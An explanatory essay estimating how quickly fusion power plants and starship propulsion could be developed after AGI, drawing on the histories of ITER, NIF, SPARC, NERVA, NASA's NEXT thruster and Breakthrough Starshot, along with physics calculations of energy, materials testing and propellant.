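People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded, so a forecast based only on them would be too optimistic. The Space Launch System began with engines that had already flown on the Space Shuttle. Congress asked for it to be ready by the end of 2016, but it flew almost six years late. It had a smaller share of the national budget than Apollo, but lack of money can't fully explain the delay, since NASA had spent about $24 billion on it by the end of 2022. Unlike SpaceX with Starship, NASA had few vehicles to risk. The main stage it fired on a test stand in 2021 was the same one it later launched, so an explosion would have delayed the programme by years.

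The nuclear-powered aircraft is a more serious warning. It was a Cold War priority, and in 1956 its engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground. But a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew, and the engineers never found a design light and powerful enough for a useful aircraft. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961.

Apollo's engineers had a great deal to build, but they started with rockets that could already reach orbit. The nuclear aircraft program had working parts but no good way to combine them. AGI might have found a better design, or shown within weeks that none existed, which would have saved most of the 15 years. The nuclear aircraft is a closer precedent than Apollo for a space technology that still has this kind of unsolved problem, and Apollo's schedule is a poor guide to how long that technology would take to develop.

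## Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be heated until it becomes a plasma, a gas in which the electrons have separated from the nuclei. In December 2022, an experiment in California became the first to release more fusion energy than its lasers delivered. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

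### A power station and a ship's reactor

A starship programme might use two very different fusion machines. One is a power station that meets the 100-megawatt standard for maturity and makes its own tritium. It can be as heavy as necessary, and a river can cool it. To support a long project, it would have to run for many years, so its inner walls must either last or be easy to replace.

The other machine is a reactor light enough to fly. A craft that takes ten years to reach a tenth of the speed of light needs at least 1.4 megawatts for every kilogram it weighs, before counting propellant. ITER, the large international experiment under construction in France, has a core of about 23,000 tonnes and a planned output of 500 megawatts. That is 22 watts per kilogram, about 65,000 times too little. ITER was not designed to be light, but small weight savings will not close a gap that large. The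 craft can also lose waste heat only by radiating it, which at 1,000 kelvin takes about 18,000 square metres of surface per gigawatt.

The power station is therefore much closer, and nearly all the evidence on schedules concerns it.

### The triple product

Physicists measure progress towards fusion with the triple product:

**triple product = density × temperature × confinement time**

Density is the number of nuclei per cubic metre. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million °C. The confinement time is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) warns that supporters of a design sometimes use the length of the experiment's pulse instead, which can make the result look better than it is.

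An ideal deuterium-tritium plasma is calculated to need a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite, or keep itself hot without outside heating. This minimum is at a temperature of 14 keV, about 160 million °C. Breaking even, which means producing as much fusion power as the plasma absorbs in heating, takes about a sixth of that triple product. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is typical of large magnetic machines, the plasma would need to hold its heat for 2.1 seconds to ignite and a third of a second to break even.

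Laser fusion reaches similar values in the opposite way. It squeezes a tiny fuel capsule to about a hundred billion times that density, and the fuel stays together for roughly a tenth of a billionth of a second.

Higher density can make up for a short confinement time, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an experiment in New Mexico. Its triple product passed 10²¹, which would be enough to break even in a hotter plasma, but its fuel reached only 2.6 keV.

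Other fuels are harder to ignite than deuterium-tritium. Deuterium and helium-3 would suit a ship because most of their energy comes out in charged particles, which magnets can steer, instead of neutrons. But igniting them requires about 18 times the triple product and nearly five times the temperature that deuterium-tritium does.

### From plasma gain to a power station

News reports of "net energy" usually refer to plasma gain (Q), the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the machine. It leaves out the electricity lost in making the heating beams, and the heat lost in making electricity. Wurzel and Hsu include both in the engineering gain, which is the electricity a plant sells divided by the electricity it feeds back into its own plasma:

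**engineering gain = η_elec × η_heat × (Q + 1) − 1**

Here η_heat is the share of the fed-back electricity that becomes heating power, and η_elec is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity, about 0.4 with steam turbines. An engineering gain of 0 means the plant generates just enough electricity to run itself, and −1 means it generates none.

| Machine | Plasma gain | η_heat | Engineering gain |
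|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic, at plasma break-even | 1 | 0.7 | −0.44 |
| Magnetic, just able to run itself | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Magnetic, at ITER's target | 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Magnetic, practical power | 20 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Laser, at the present record | 4.13 | 0.007 | −0.99 |
| Laser, same shot with a modern laser | 4.13 | 0.1 | −0.79 |
| Laser, practical power | 100 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California holds the laser fusion record. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it, reports that a shot in April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. But the laser draws about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, so a power station using the same process would generate little more than 1 per cent of the electricity it consumed. No magnetic machine has reached a plasma gain of 1. The highest is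 still 0.64, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain achieved in 1997.

A power station needs more than a good engineering gain, because its pumps and refrigerators also use electricity and it has to keep running. A plant that runs for half the year must deliver 200 megawatts while it is on to average 100. In 2023, JET set the record for the most energy from one magnetic fusion experiment, at 69 megajoules, which a plant with 400 megawatts of fusion power would release in under a fifth of a second.

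### The remaining problems

The table lists six problems in roughly the order they arise in a development programme, and marks whether thinking or waiting takes up most of the time on each.

| Problem | What engineers still have to show | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control | A hot plasma that stays stable and never damages the machine | Thinking |
| Exhaust heat | Surfaces that survive the escaping heat for months | Waiting |
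| Tritium breeding | A plant that makes at least as much tritium as it burns | Waiting |
| Neutron damage | Walls that stay strong under years of bombardment | Waiting |
| Maintenance | Robots that replace radioactive parts quickly | Thinking |
| Cost | Electricity cheap enough to be worth building plants for | Waiting |

Maintenance counts as thinking because engineers can build several full-size, non-radioactive copies at once and practise on them. Reducing cost counts as waiting because builders usually learn to make machines cheaply by making many of them.

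**Exhaust heat** leaves a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic vessel, through a part called the divertor. ITER's divertor has to withstand 10 megawatts per square metre, about 7,000 times the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere. Better magnetic shapes can spread the heat out. Researchers at Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak reported in 2021 that a long exhaust channel reduced the heat at least tenfold, and World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) describes its highest plasma pressure so far and progress against instabilities. MAST Upgrade's pulses last seconds, and it is still unknown how much a divertor would wear over a year at full power.

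**Tritium** is scarce. It decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, and the world's civilian stock, mostly from Canadian-style heavy-water reactors, is only about 25 to 30 kilograms. A plant with 400 megawatts of fusion power would burn 22 kilograms a year, so it would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a blanket containing lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape or hit something else, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons, such as beryllium or lead.

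No fusion machine has bred its own fuel. Britain's LIBRTI programme will study breeding with a separate neutron source, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) reports that the American company joined in July. A small breeding surplus also limits how fast operators can start new plants. A plant that breeds 10 per cent more fuel than it burns saves about 2.2 kilograms a year, so a second plant that needs 5 kilograms to start has to wait more than two years.

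### A material test that takes years

Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion knock atoms in the reactor wall out of place. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), where 1 dpa means each atom has moved once on average. Most atoms settle back into the crystal, but the remaining gaps can make the metal swell or turn brittle. The neutrons also create helium inside the metal, which makes both problems worse.

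Suppose a wall must survive 50 displacements per atom (dpa) and a test facility delivers 20 dpa a year. One test takes 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5 years. If the first alloy fails and the engineers need the result to choose a second, testing the second takes another 2.5 years. The two tests therefore take at least five years, however quickly the engineers design the second alloy.

These figures are realistic. Steel in a power station's wall would receive about 10 dpa per year of full-power operation. European designers plan a first set of walls for 20 dpa and a second for 50. ITER won't test walls at these doses, because its own will receive no more than about 3 dpa over its whole life.

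The best test facility now planned is IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain. An accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at a stream of liquid lithium to produce neutrons with energies close to those from fusion. The facility is designed to expose material samples to 50 dpa in less than three years, but only in a space of about a tenth of a litre. The partners began the construction phase in 2023 and expected it to take about ten years. Physicists proposed a larger predecessor in the 1990s, but nobody built it.

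Breakdowns would lengthen the tests in this example. If the source delivers 20 dpa per year of continuous running but runs only 70 per cent of the time, each test takes 3.6 years and the two together take 7.1 years. Engineers also need several months to let the samples cool and examine them.

AGI has three ways to shorten this:

- **Test many alloys together.** Small samples of dozens of alloys could go in at once, so a second round would be necessary only if all of them failed or if the results pointed to something better.
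- **Take some samples out early.** If an alloy is clearly failing after one year, its replacement can go in then, and the pair of tests takes 3.5 years. But some steels hardly swell at all until they reach a certain dose and then swell quickly, so a good early result proves little.
- **Use a faster kind of damage.** Beams of heavy ions can reach 50 dpa within days. They damage only a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is too thin for testing a weld or a load-bearing plate. Fission reactors can damage larger pieces, but they usually create far less helium in steel for each displacement.

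Ion-beam testing is an accelerated life test with the usual weaknesses, so it is most useful for ruling out bad alloys before the slow test starts.

### How long fusion machines have taken

| Machine | Starting point | Planned first operation | Actual or expected | Years planned | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Treaty, 2006 | 2016 | 2034 | 10 | 28 |
| NIF | Construction, 1997 | About 2003 | 2009 | 6 | 12 |
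| Wendelstein 7-X | Approval, 1996 | 2006 | 2015 | 10 | 19 |
| SPARC | Construction, 2021 | 2025 | After August 2026 | 4 | More than 5 |

#### ITER

Assembly of the ITER tokamak is six months ahead of the schedule adopted in 2024, according to 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. Crews installed the seventh of nine sections in late November. They took 24 hours to lower a 1,400-tonne section between two others, with five centimetres to spare on each side. The last two sections should be in place by the second quarter of 2027.

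*Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes how twelve robots then have to weld the nine sections into one vessel without distorting it. Research is due to start about seven years after the last section is installed, and deuterium-tritium experiments only in 2039. Much of the delay so far came from physical faults. In 2022, for instance, ITER had to start repairing cracked cooling pipes and vessel sections whose edges did not match.

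#### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility took 12 years to build and almost 14 more to reach a plasma gain above 1. Its managers had hoped to do so by 2012, and their simulations had supported that timeline. AGI might have found the mistakes in the simulations sooner, but it would have needed the failed shots to know that they were wrong.

*National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton 2026) reports that debris from the higher-energy shots was damaging the final optics in ways not seen before, and that NIF had cut its laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules until it could refurbish them. Brunton, who directs the facility, blames late funding for letting the problem grow. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, which should yield more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy, is due in 2032 if the money arrives. The optics in a laser fusion power station would have to survive about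 ten shots a second.

#### Wendelstein 7-X

Wendelstein 7-X is a stellarator, which holds its plasma with twisted magnets and can run for longer than most tokamaks. Faults in the magnets delayed it by several years. In May 2025, it set a record triple product for long pulses and held it for 43 seconds. It does not use tritium, and its builders never intended it to produce net energy.

#### SPARC

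SPARC is a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. Its magnets use a superconducting tape that allows much stronger fields than older materials, so the machine can be far smaller than ITER. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) wrote in August that SPARC would start in the coming months. Shankland works for CFS, so his confidence is unsurprising, but the company had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets and found them nearly identical. SPARC is designed for a plasma gain above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still reach its first goal of 1.

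SPARC is the best evidence that fusion machines don't have to take decades to build. JET also supports this, since it went from the start of construction to first plasma in about five years, in 1983.

### What the companies have delivered

| Company | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFS | Net fusion energy in 2025 | SPARC not yet running in August |
| Helion | Net electricity in 2024; power for Microsoft from 2028 | Prototype running, power station under construction, no net electricity announced |
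| General Fusion | 100 million °C by 2025; close to break-even by 2026 | 12 million °C in October |
| Pacific Fusion | More energy out than the whole facility stores for a shot, by 2030 | Construction began in August |

Helion has the most ambitious date. In June, *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (Tech Times, 2026) still gave 2028 for the Microsoft contract, but *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found the company hedging by September. Helion is already building the power station in Washington State (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). This could save years, but it could also leave Helion with the wrong building if the prototype forces a redesign.

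Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is taking a similar risk. In September, before SPARC had proved the design, the company announced its largest single order of magnet tape, for the ARC power stations that will follow SPARC (CFS, 2026). The first ARC plant, in Virginia, is due in the early 2030s.

General Fusion compresses its plasma mechanically. *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (MindLounge, 2026) describes the company's latest result, in which the plasma passed 1 keV. That is a real advance for its method, but an ideal plasma ignites most easily at 14 keV. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company Fuse produced 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot. Even if they all came from deuterium-tritium reactions, the shot released less than 4 joules, and NIF's best shot released over two million times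 as much.

None of the three older companies has met its original date. The delays so far are mostly a few years, which is better than ITER's record. But the companies still have to solve the harder problems of breeding tritium and surviving neutron damage, which only begin to matter once a machine produces a lot of fusion.

### What AI has done for fusion

AI has helped most with controlling and simulating plasma. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published the best-known result, from a tokamak in Lausanne called TCV. They trained a neural network in a simulation of the machine, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The network then controlled the real tokamak, reading about 90 measurements and adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Engineers had previously designed a separate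 controller for each part of the job.

Later work has made simulation much faster:

- **Heat on the walls.** In 2025, researchers at CFS and two US national laboratories trained a program called HEAT-ML to find which parts of SPARC's exhaust surfaces lie in magnetic shadow. It cut a calculation of about 30 minutes to a few milliseconds.
- **Turbulence.** GyroSwin, a 2025 model from Austrian and British researchers, cut the computing cost of detailed turbulence simulations about a thousandfold.
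- **Laser shots.** Livermore physicists reported in 2025 that their model, trained on about 150,000 simulations and corrected with real shots, had given the successful experiment of December 2022 a better than 70 per cent chance of ignition beforehand.
- **Whole machines.** In January 2026, CFS announced a computer copy of SPARC with Siemens and Nvidia, which it hopes will replace years of manual experiments with weeks of simulation.

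HEAT-ML can help engineers choose a better shape for a wall tile before they make it, but they still have to test the tile in a hot plasma. The Livermore result comes closest to saving time on physical experiments, because a reliable forecast lets physicists skip shots that would probably fail.

Some important fusion problems were held up by the lack of an idea. Physicists had known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once it receives enough heating power, but they couldn't reliably calculate how much it needed. Gayoung Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a group in Lausanne has now produced a model that can. Experimenters had been collecting data on the effect for 44 years, and a large AI workforce might have found the answer decades earlier. AGI could solve fusion problems of this kind much faster.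 Experiments on SPARC could then test the model at magnetic field strengths well above those of most earlier tokamaks.

### How long after AGI?

A programme that starts without a working net-energy machine has to build one, learn from it, then build a power station and run it for a year. The fast case below assumes robots and round-the-clock work halve the five years it took to build JET. The middle case uses roughly the best human building times, and the slow case uses times closer to those for NIF and Wendelstein 7-X.

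| Step | Fast (years) | Middle (years) | Slow (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an experimental machine | 2.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Run it until it works well | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Build the power station | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Bring it to full power | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Run it for a full year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **14** | **29** |

The two builds alone take 5.5, 11 or 22 years. If SPARC or a rival succeeds before AGI arrives, the first two steps are no longer needed and the totals fall to 4.5, 8 or 14 years.

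The material tests do not have to delay the first station. Today's best reactor steels should last to about 20 dpa, or two years at full power, long enough for the year-long run. If the builders waited for a proven 50-dpa alloy before starting, the fast case with a successful SPARC would rise from 4.5 to 10.5 years, because two tests, each followed by half a year of examination, would take six years in total. Building a neutron source first would add several more years. A sensible programme would build the station with replaceable walls and keep testing alloys while it runs.

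A reasonable estimate for a mature power station is about 5 to 15 years after AGI, because SPARC is nearly finished. European plans put a demonstration plant at around 2050, some 25 years from now, so development would be roughly 2 to 5 times faster, far less than the factors of 100 or more in the boldest forecasts. The estimate could be too long if AGI finds a much simpler reactor that fits in a workshop, since small machines are quick to build and replace. It could be too short if breeding tritium needs a third machine. A reactor light enough for a ship would take longer, because nobody has built even a small working version.

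### Solar power instead

A first launch may not need fusion. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. Averaged over day, night and weather, their output is about that of 840 fusion plants of 100 megawatts each. AGI could build more panels without inventing anything, and under Binder's design, solar power built by robots could double in weeks.

Sunlight could also supply enough energy for a probe. In orbit near the Earth, 35 square kilometres of panels with 30 per cent efficiency would generate the 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules needed for a one-tonne craft in a year. If only 1 per cent of the electricity became kinetic energy, the panels would have to cover 3,500 square kilometres, a square 59 kilometres on each side. The structure would be huge, but its parts would all be alike, and engineers could test the first ones within days.

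This works for craft that receive their energy from a power source near the Sun, such as sails pushed by lasers. It also works for mines on Mercury or the nearer asteroids, and for factories on the Moon if they can store enough power for the two-week nights. A programme of that kind could remove fusion from its longest chain of dependent steps.

Sunlight is of little use to an interstellar ship with its own engine. It is 27 times weaker at Jupiter than at Earth and 900 times weaker at Neptune, and a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cover the distance from the Sun to Neptune in 42 hours. A small fission reactor could run the ship's radio and computers between the stars. Slowing a heavy probe at its destination would take far more power, and fusion is still one of the few candidates for supplying it.

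## Advanced propulsion

A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light covers 30,000 kilometres a second. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, about 1,800 times slower. Better versions of today's engines can't reach a tenth of the speed of light, because they would need an impossible amount of propellant.

### Energy and propellant

Each kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of ½ × (3 × 10⁷)², or 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. Accelerating it to that speed takes 125 gigawatt-hours, before any losses. A kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen, the best rocket fuel in common use, releases about 13 million joules, 34 million times less.

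A rocket also has to carry the material it throws backwards. The rocket equation gives the amount:

**change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)**

A ship's mass ratio is its starting mass divided by its final mass. A ship with an exhaust speed of 10,000 kilometres a second has to gain three times that speed to reach a tenth of the speed of light. Its mass ratio is e³, or about 20, so 19 of every 20 tonnes at the start are propellant. If the ship also has to stop, the total change in speed doubles and the mass ratio rises to e⁶, or about 400.

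The table compares four engines on ships with a mass ratio of 20.

| Engine | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Top speed (km/s) | Time to Alpha Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.5 | 13 | 98,000 years |
| Nuclear thermal | 8.3 | 25 | 53,000 years |
| Ion thruster | 39 | 116 | 11,000 years |
| Fusion, as designed on paper | 10,000 | 30,000 | 44 years |

Carrying more propellant would not make the slower engines fast enough for a starship. To reach a tenth of the speed of light, the ion thruster would need a mass ratio of about 10³³⁷, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A starship needs either a much faster exhaust or an engine it doesn't carry, such as a laser that pushes a sail or the magnetic guns in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

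### Nuclear thermal rockets

In a nuclear thermal rocket, hydrogen flows through a hot reactor and expands out of a nozzle. *Experience Gained from the Space Nuclear Rocket Program (Rover)* (Koenig, 1986) describes the history of the American attempt to build one, which began in 1955 and included an engine project called NERVA.

| Date | Reactor or engine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Kiwi-A | 70 megawatts for 5 minutes, with damage to the core |
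| November 1962 | Kiwi-B4A | Stopped at half power as pieces of the core flew out |
| May 1964 | Kiwi-B4D | First run at full design power; nozzle tubes burst after 60 seconds |
| December 1967 | NRX-A6 | 1,100 megawatts for an hour |
| June 1968 | Phoebus-2A | More than 4,000 megawatts for 12.5 minutes |
| December 1968 | Pewee | 40 minutes with hydrogen at about 2,550 kelvin |
| March 1969 | XE′ | A complete engine ran for 115 minutes in total, with 28 restarts |
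| 1972 | Nuclear Furnace | New fuels ran for 109 minutes |

After the failure in November 1962, the engineers spent 18 months finding and fixing the fault. They pumped gas through cores that contained no uranium and found that the flow was shaking the fuel apart. A modern simulation might have predicted this, so AGI could have saved much of that time. Faster thinking would have helped less with shortages at the test site. Several runs ended when the site ran out of liquid hydrogen, and the XE′ engine could run at full power for only about 10 minutes at a time because there was too little cooling water.

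The United States ended the programme in January 1973 after spending about $1.5 billion. Koenig saw no technical barrier to a flight, but nobody had shown that an engine could meet the final goal of 10 hours of operation and up to 60 starts.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a new attempt at nuclear propulsion, called DRACO, in 2020. NASA joined in 2023, and the two agencies planned a flight by 2027, but DARPA cancelled the project in 2025 before anything flew. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, said cheaper launches had weakened the case for an efficient engine, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). If propellant is cheap to launch, a less efficient rocket can carry more of it. The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* adds that DARPA did not want to pay for the ground-test facilities the engine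 needed.

The same article reports that the United States has spent nearly $20 billion, adjusted for inflation, on nuclear power and propulsion in space. It has launched only one reactor, in 1965. Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official, attributes this to a lack of missions that needed the technology, rather than a lack of physics, money or people. If she is right, the engineering could take far less time than the 70 years that have passed since 1955. The programme went from its first reactor test to a one-hour run in about eight years.

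A new engine would still have to pass a full-power ground test and then a flight test. Even a perfect one would be useful only within the solar system, because exhaust speed rises with the square root of temperature, and a solid reactor melts long before its exhaust is fast enough for a starship.

### Nuclear electric engines

A nuclear electric engine turns a reactor's heat into electricity, which accelerates charged atoms to much higher speeds than heat alone could. NASA plans to fly one on Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a 12-tonne spacecraft that will carry three small helicopters to Mars. NASA announced the mission in March 2026 and plans to launch it in December 2028, which leaves 33 months to finish the craft (Nuclear News, *NASA announces plan for space nuclear propulsion by 2028*, 2026). NASA is saving time by reusing existing hardware, including a nearly complete spacecraft body.

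In November, NASA (2026) announced that it had settled the main features of the design. The reactor will start only after the craft has left Earth orbit. It will run for a while, then shut down, and solar panels will supply the power for the cruise to Mars, according to Jspace News' *SR-1 Freedom review settles a shorter reactor boom* (2026). NASA plans to restart the reactor at Mars but has not decided how long it will run there. A successful flight would show that the parts work together in deep space, but it might provide little evidence of how they would hold up over years of use.

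Nuclear electric engines could carry heavy cargo to the asteroids, but they produce far too little power for their weight to make a fast trip to another star. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* lists an output of 20 kilowatts, or 1.7 watts for each kilogram of spacecraft. If all that power went into the craft's motion for ten years, its speed would increase by about 32 kilometres a second. Reaching a tenth of the speed of light in the same time would take about 860,000 times as much power per kilogram.

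#### An endurance test of more than five years

Electric thrusters produce little thrust, so they have to run for years. NASA ran a life test of its NEXT ion thruster from June 2005 to February 2014. *End-of-test Performance and Wear Characterization of NASA's Evolutionary Xenon Thruster (NEXT)* reports that the thruster operated for 51,184 hours, or 5.8 years, and used 918 kilograms of xenon. Running it without interruption would have shortened the 8.7-year test by almost three years, but that many hours of operation could not have taken less than 5.8 years.

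The main known risk was that some ions would hit the metal grid that accelerates them and wear grooves into it. Shastry, Herman and colleagues found in *NASA’s Evolutionary Xenon Thruster (NEXT) Long-Duration Test as of 736 kg* that the wear agreed well with predictions made before the test. They estimated from their models that the grooves would take more than 45,000 hours to go through the grid. The thruster still worked when the team chose to end the test.

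That agreement supports shorter tests. If engineers can measure a groove precisely after a few thousand hours and trust the model, they can calculate the rest of the wear. But the test was also meant to find unknown mechanisms that limit the thruster's life, according to *Post-Test Inspection of NASA's Evolutionary Xenon Thruster Long-Duration Test Hardware* by Shastry and Soulas. A short test can't rule out a fault that first appears in the fourth year. AGI could cut testing time a great deal for a thruster similar to NEXT, but much less for a new kind of engine.

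### Fusion rockets

The best-known detailed design for a fusion starship is Project Daedalus, which members of the British Interplanetary Society worked on from 1973 to 1978. Electron beams would strike 250 small pellets of deuterium and helium-3 every second. Each pellet would explode, and a magnetic field would direct the plasma out of the back of the ship.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
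| Propellant | 46,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| Mass of one pellet | 2.8 grams | 0.29 grams |
| Exhaust speed | 10,600 km/s | 9,200 km/s |
| Firing time | 2.05 years | 1.76 years |
| Speed at the end | 7 per cent of light speed | 12 per cent of light speed |

The ship would take about 50 years to carry 450 tonnes of instruments and equipment to Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away, and would fly past without slowing down.

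Each pellet in the first stage would have to put about 160 gigajoules into the exhaust, as much energy as 38 tonnes of TNT. The National Ignition Facility's record shot released less than a ten-thousandth of that. The exhaust would carry 40 terawatts, roughly twice the rate at which the world uses energy, so nobody could run the full engine on the ground. Engineers could test smaller pellets, the electron beams and the magnetic nozzle separately, but would then have to fire a complete engine in space.

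The engine would also have to fire about 30 billion pellets without repair. A test at ten times the normal rate would fire them all in less than five months, but the engine would have to shed heat ten times as fast, so the result might not apply to a real flight.

Daedalus also needs about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is very rare on Earth. Its designers proposed mining it from Jupiter's atmosphere over 20 years. A ship that burned only deuterium wouldn't need this mining, but its fuel would be harder to ignite and would release more of its energy as neutrons, which a magnetic nozzle can't direct.

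Fusion rockets are now at about readiness level 2. A rough schedule would be four years to make the pellets work on the ground, three to build and fire a small engine in space, and five to build and fuel the ship, for a total of 12 years. Daedalus would then fire for about 3.4 years before it passed a tenth of the speed of light. Reaching that speed would therefore take more than 15 years even with no major failure, and several decades seems more likely.

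AGI might make such a huge ship unnecessary. According to Centauri Dreams, Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter estimated that a probe with human-level AI would weigh hundreds of tonnes with the computers they expected in 2050, close to the Daedalus payload. They thought the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if computers kept improving at the same rate. Making the payload lighter may be much easier than building a 50,000-tonne rocket.

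**Antimatter** would be an even better fuel. When it meets ordinary matter, both turn entirely into energy, so 2.5 grams of antimatter could in principle bring a one-kilogram probe to a tenth of the speed of light. But all the antiprotons laboratories have ever made weigh less than a millionth of a gram. Engineers would first have to build an industry to make the fuel, then find a way to store it safely for years.

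### Sails pushed by light

Light exerts a tiny pressure when it bounces off a mirror. Japan's IKAROS, launched in 2010, was the first craft to use this pressure for propulsion between planets. Its square sail, 14 metres on a side, produced about 1.1 millinewtons of thrust, roughly the weight of a tenth of a gram on Earth. LightSail 2 used a sail to change its Earth orbit in 2019, and NASA's ACS3 opened an 80-square-metre sail in 2024, although one of its booms bent slightly. These flights show that a craft can unfold a thin sail and steer with it. Sunlight is too weak for a starship, since IKAROS would need about 260,000 years to reach a tenth of the speed of light even if sunlight didn't fade with distance.

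Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, would use lasers instead. According to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, a rocket would release a craft about as heavy as a paperclip, with a sail four metres wide. Lasers on the ground would then push it with 100 gigawatts of light until it reached 20 per cent of the speed of light.

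The physics is simple enough to calculate by hand. Take a two-gram craft with a perfect mirror and a target of 10 per cent:

1. The force is twice the laser power divided by the speed of light. For 100 gigawatts, this is 667 newtons.
2. That force accelerates two grams at 333,000 metres per second squared, or 34,000 times Earth's gravity.
3. The craft reaches its target speed in 90 seconds, after 1.35 million kilometres.
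4. To keep infrared laser light on a four-metre sail at that distance, the array has to be about 900 metres wide. Reaching 20 per cent would take four times the distance, and so an array about 3.5 kilometres wide.

A tenth of the laser energy becomes the craft's kinetic energy. If the lasers turn half their electricity into light, one launch uses about 5 gigawatt-hours. That is a small amount for a national grid, but the array has to draw it in 90 seconds, which requires 200 gigawatts. The batteries of roughly a million electric cars could supply that much power.

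Heavy craft are far harder to accelerate this way. With the same lasers, a one-tonne probe would take 1.4 years to reach a tenth of the speed of light, and in that time it would travel 4,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Even with a sail one kilometre wide, the laser array would have to be about 1,750 kilometres across to keep its beam on target. Starshot's craft has to be tiny so that it can finish accelerating while the lasers can still hit it.

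#### Where Starshot stands

| Part | What people have shown | What Starshot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers whose waves line up | Tens of them, in a laboratory | Perhaps 100 million of one kilowatt each, outdoors |
| Cost of the lasers | $100 per watt | $0.01 to $0.05 per watt |
| Sail | Pieces of silicon nitride joined at the scale of millimetres | Four metres wide, weighing one gram |
| Tiny spacecraft | 105 chip-sized satellites released in Earth orbit in 2019 | One that survives the launch and decades in space |
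| Link to Earth | Designs | A readable signal from over four light-years away |

At today's price, 100 gigawatts of lasers would cost $10 trillion, about a third of annual US GDP. At the target price, they would cost $1 billion to $5 billion.

The sail is just as demanding. During launch, the light hitting it would be nearly six million times as intense as sunlight near the Earth. If it absorbed one part in a thousand of that light, it would reach about 2,900 kelvin and fall apart. At one part in 100,000, an ideal sail would stay at around 900 kelvin. The sail would also have to keep itself on the beam, because by the end of the push it would be 4.5 light-seconds away and any correction from the ground would arrive at least nine seconds late.

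Starshot is on hold. Benford (2026), who led its sail team, insists in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* that the project was paused in 2024, not cancelled. He argues that the first phase achieved its goal of looking for problems that would make the idea impossible, and he says the team found credible solutions on paper. But he puts the results at readiness level 2 and agrees that they still need experiments. The final report remains unpublished.

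Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the project, estimates that it spent $4.5 million, and Benford estimates $25 million. Both figures are far below the $100 million that Milner promised. Lubin told Scientific American that a launch would take 30 to 50 years of very hard work by many people. Kelvin Long, another participant, suggested 30 or 40 years. Nobody has yet tried this work with a large budget, so the slow progress since 2016 is weak evidence of how fast it could go.

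### How long a test flight takes

A very fast craft can complete a long test flight quickly. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would cover 550 astronomical units (550 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun) in about 32 days, and its radio signal would take just over three days to reach Earth. Voyager 1 would need about 150 years to travel the same distance.

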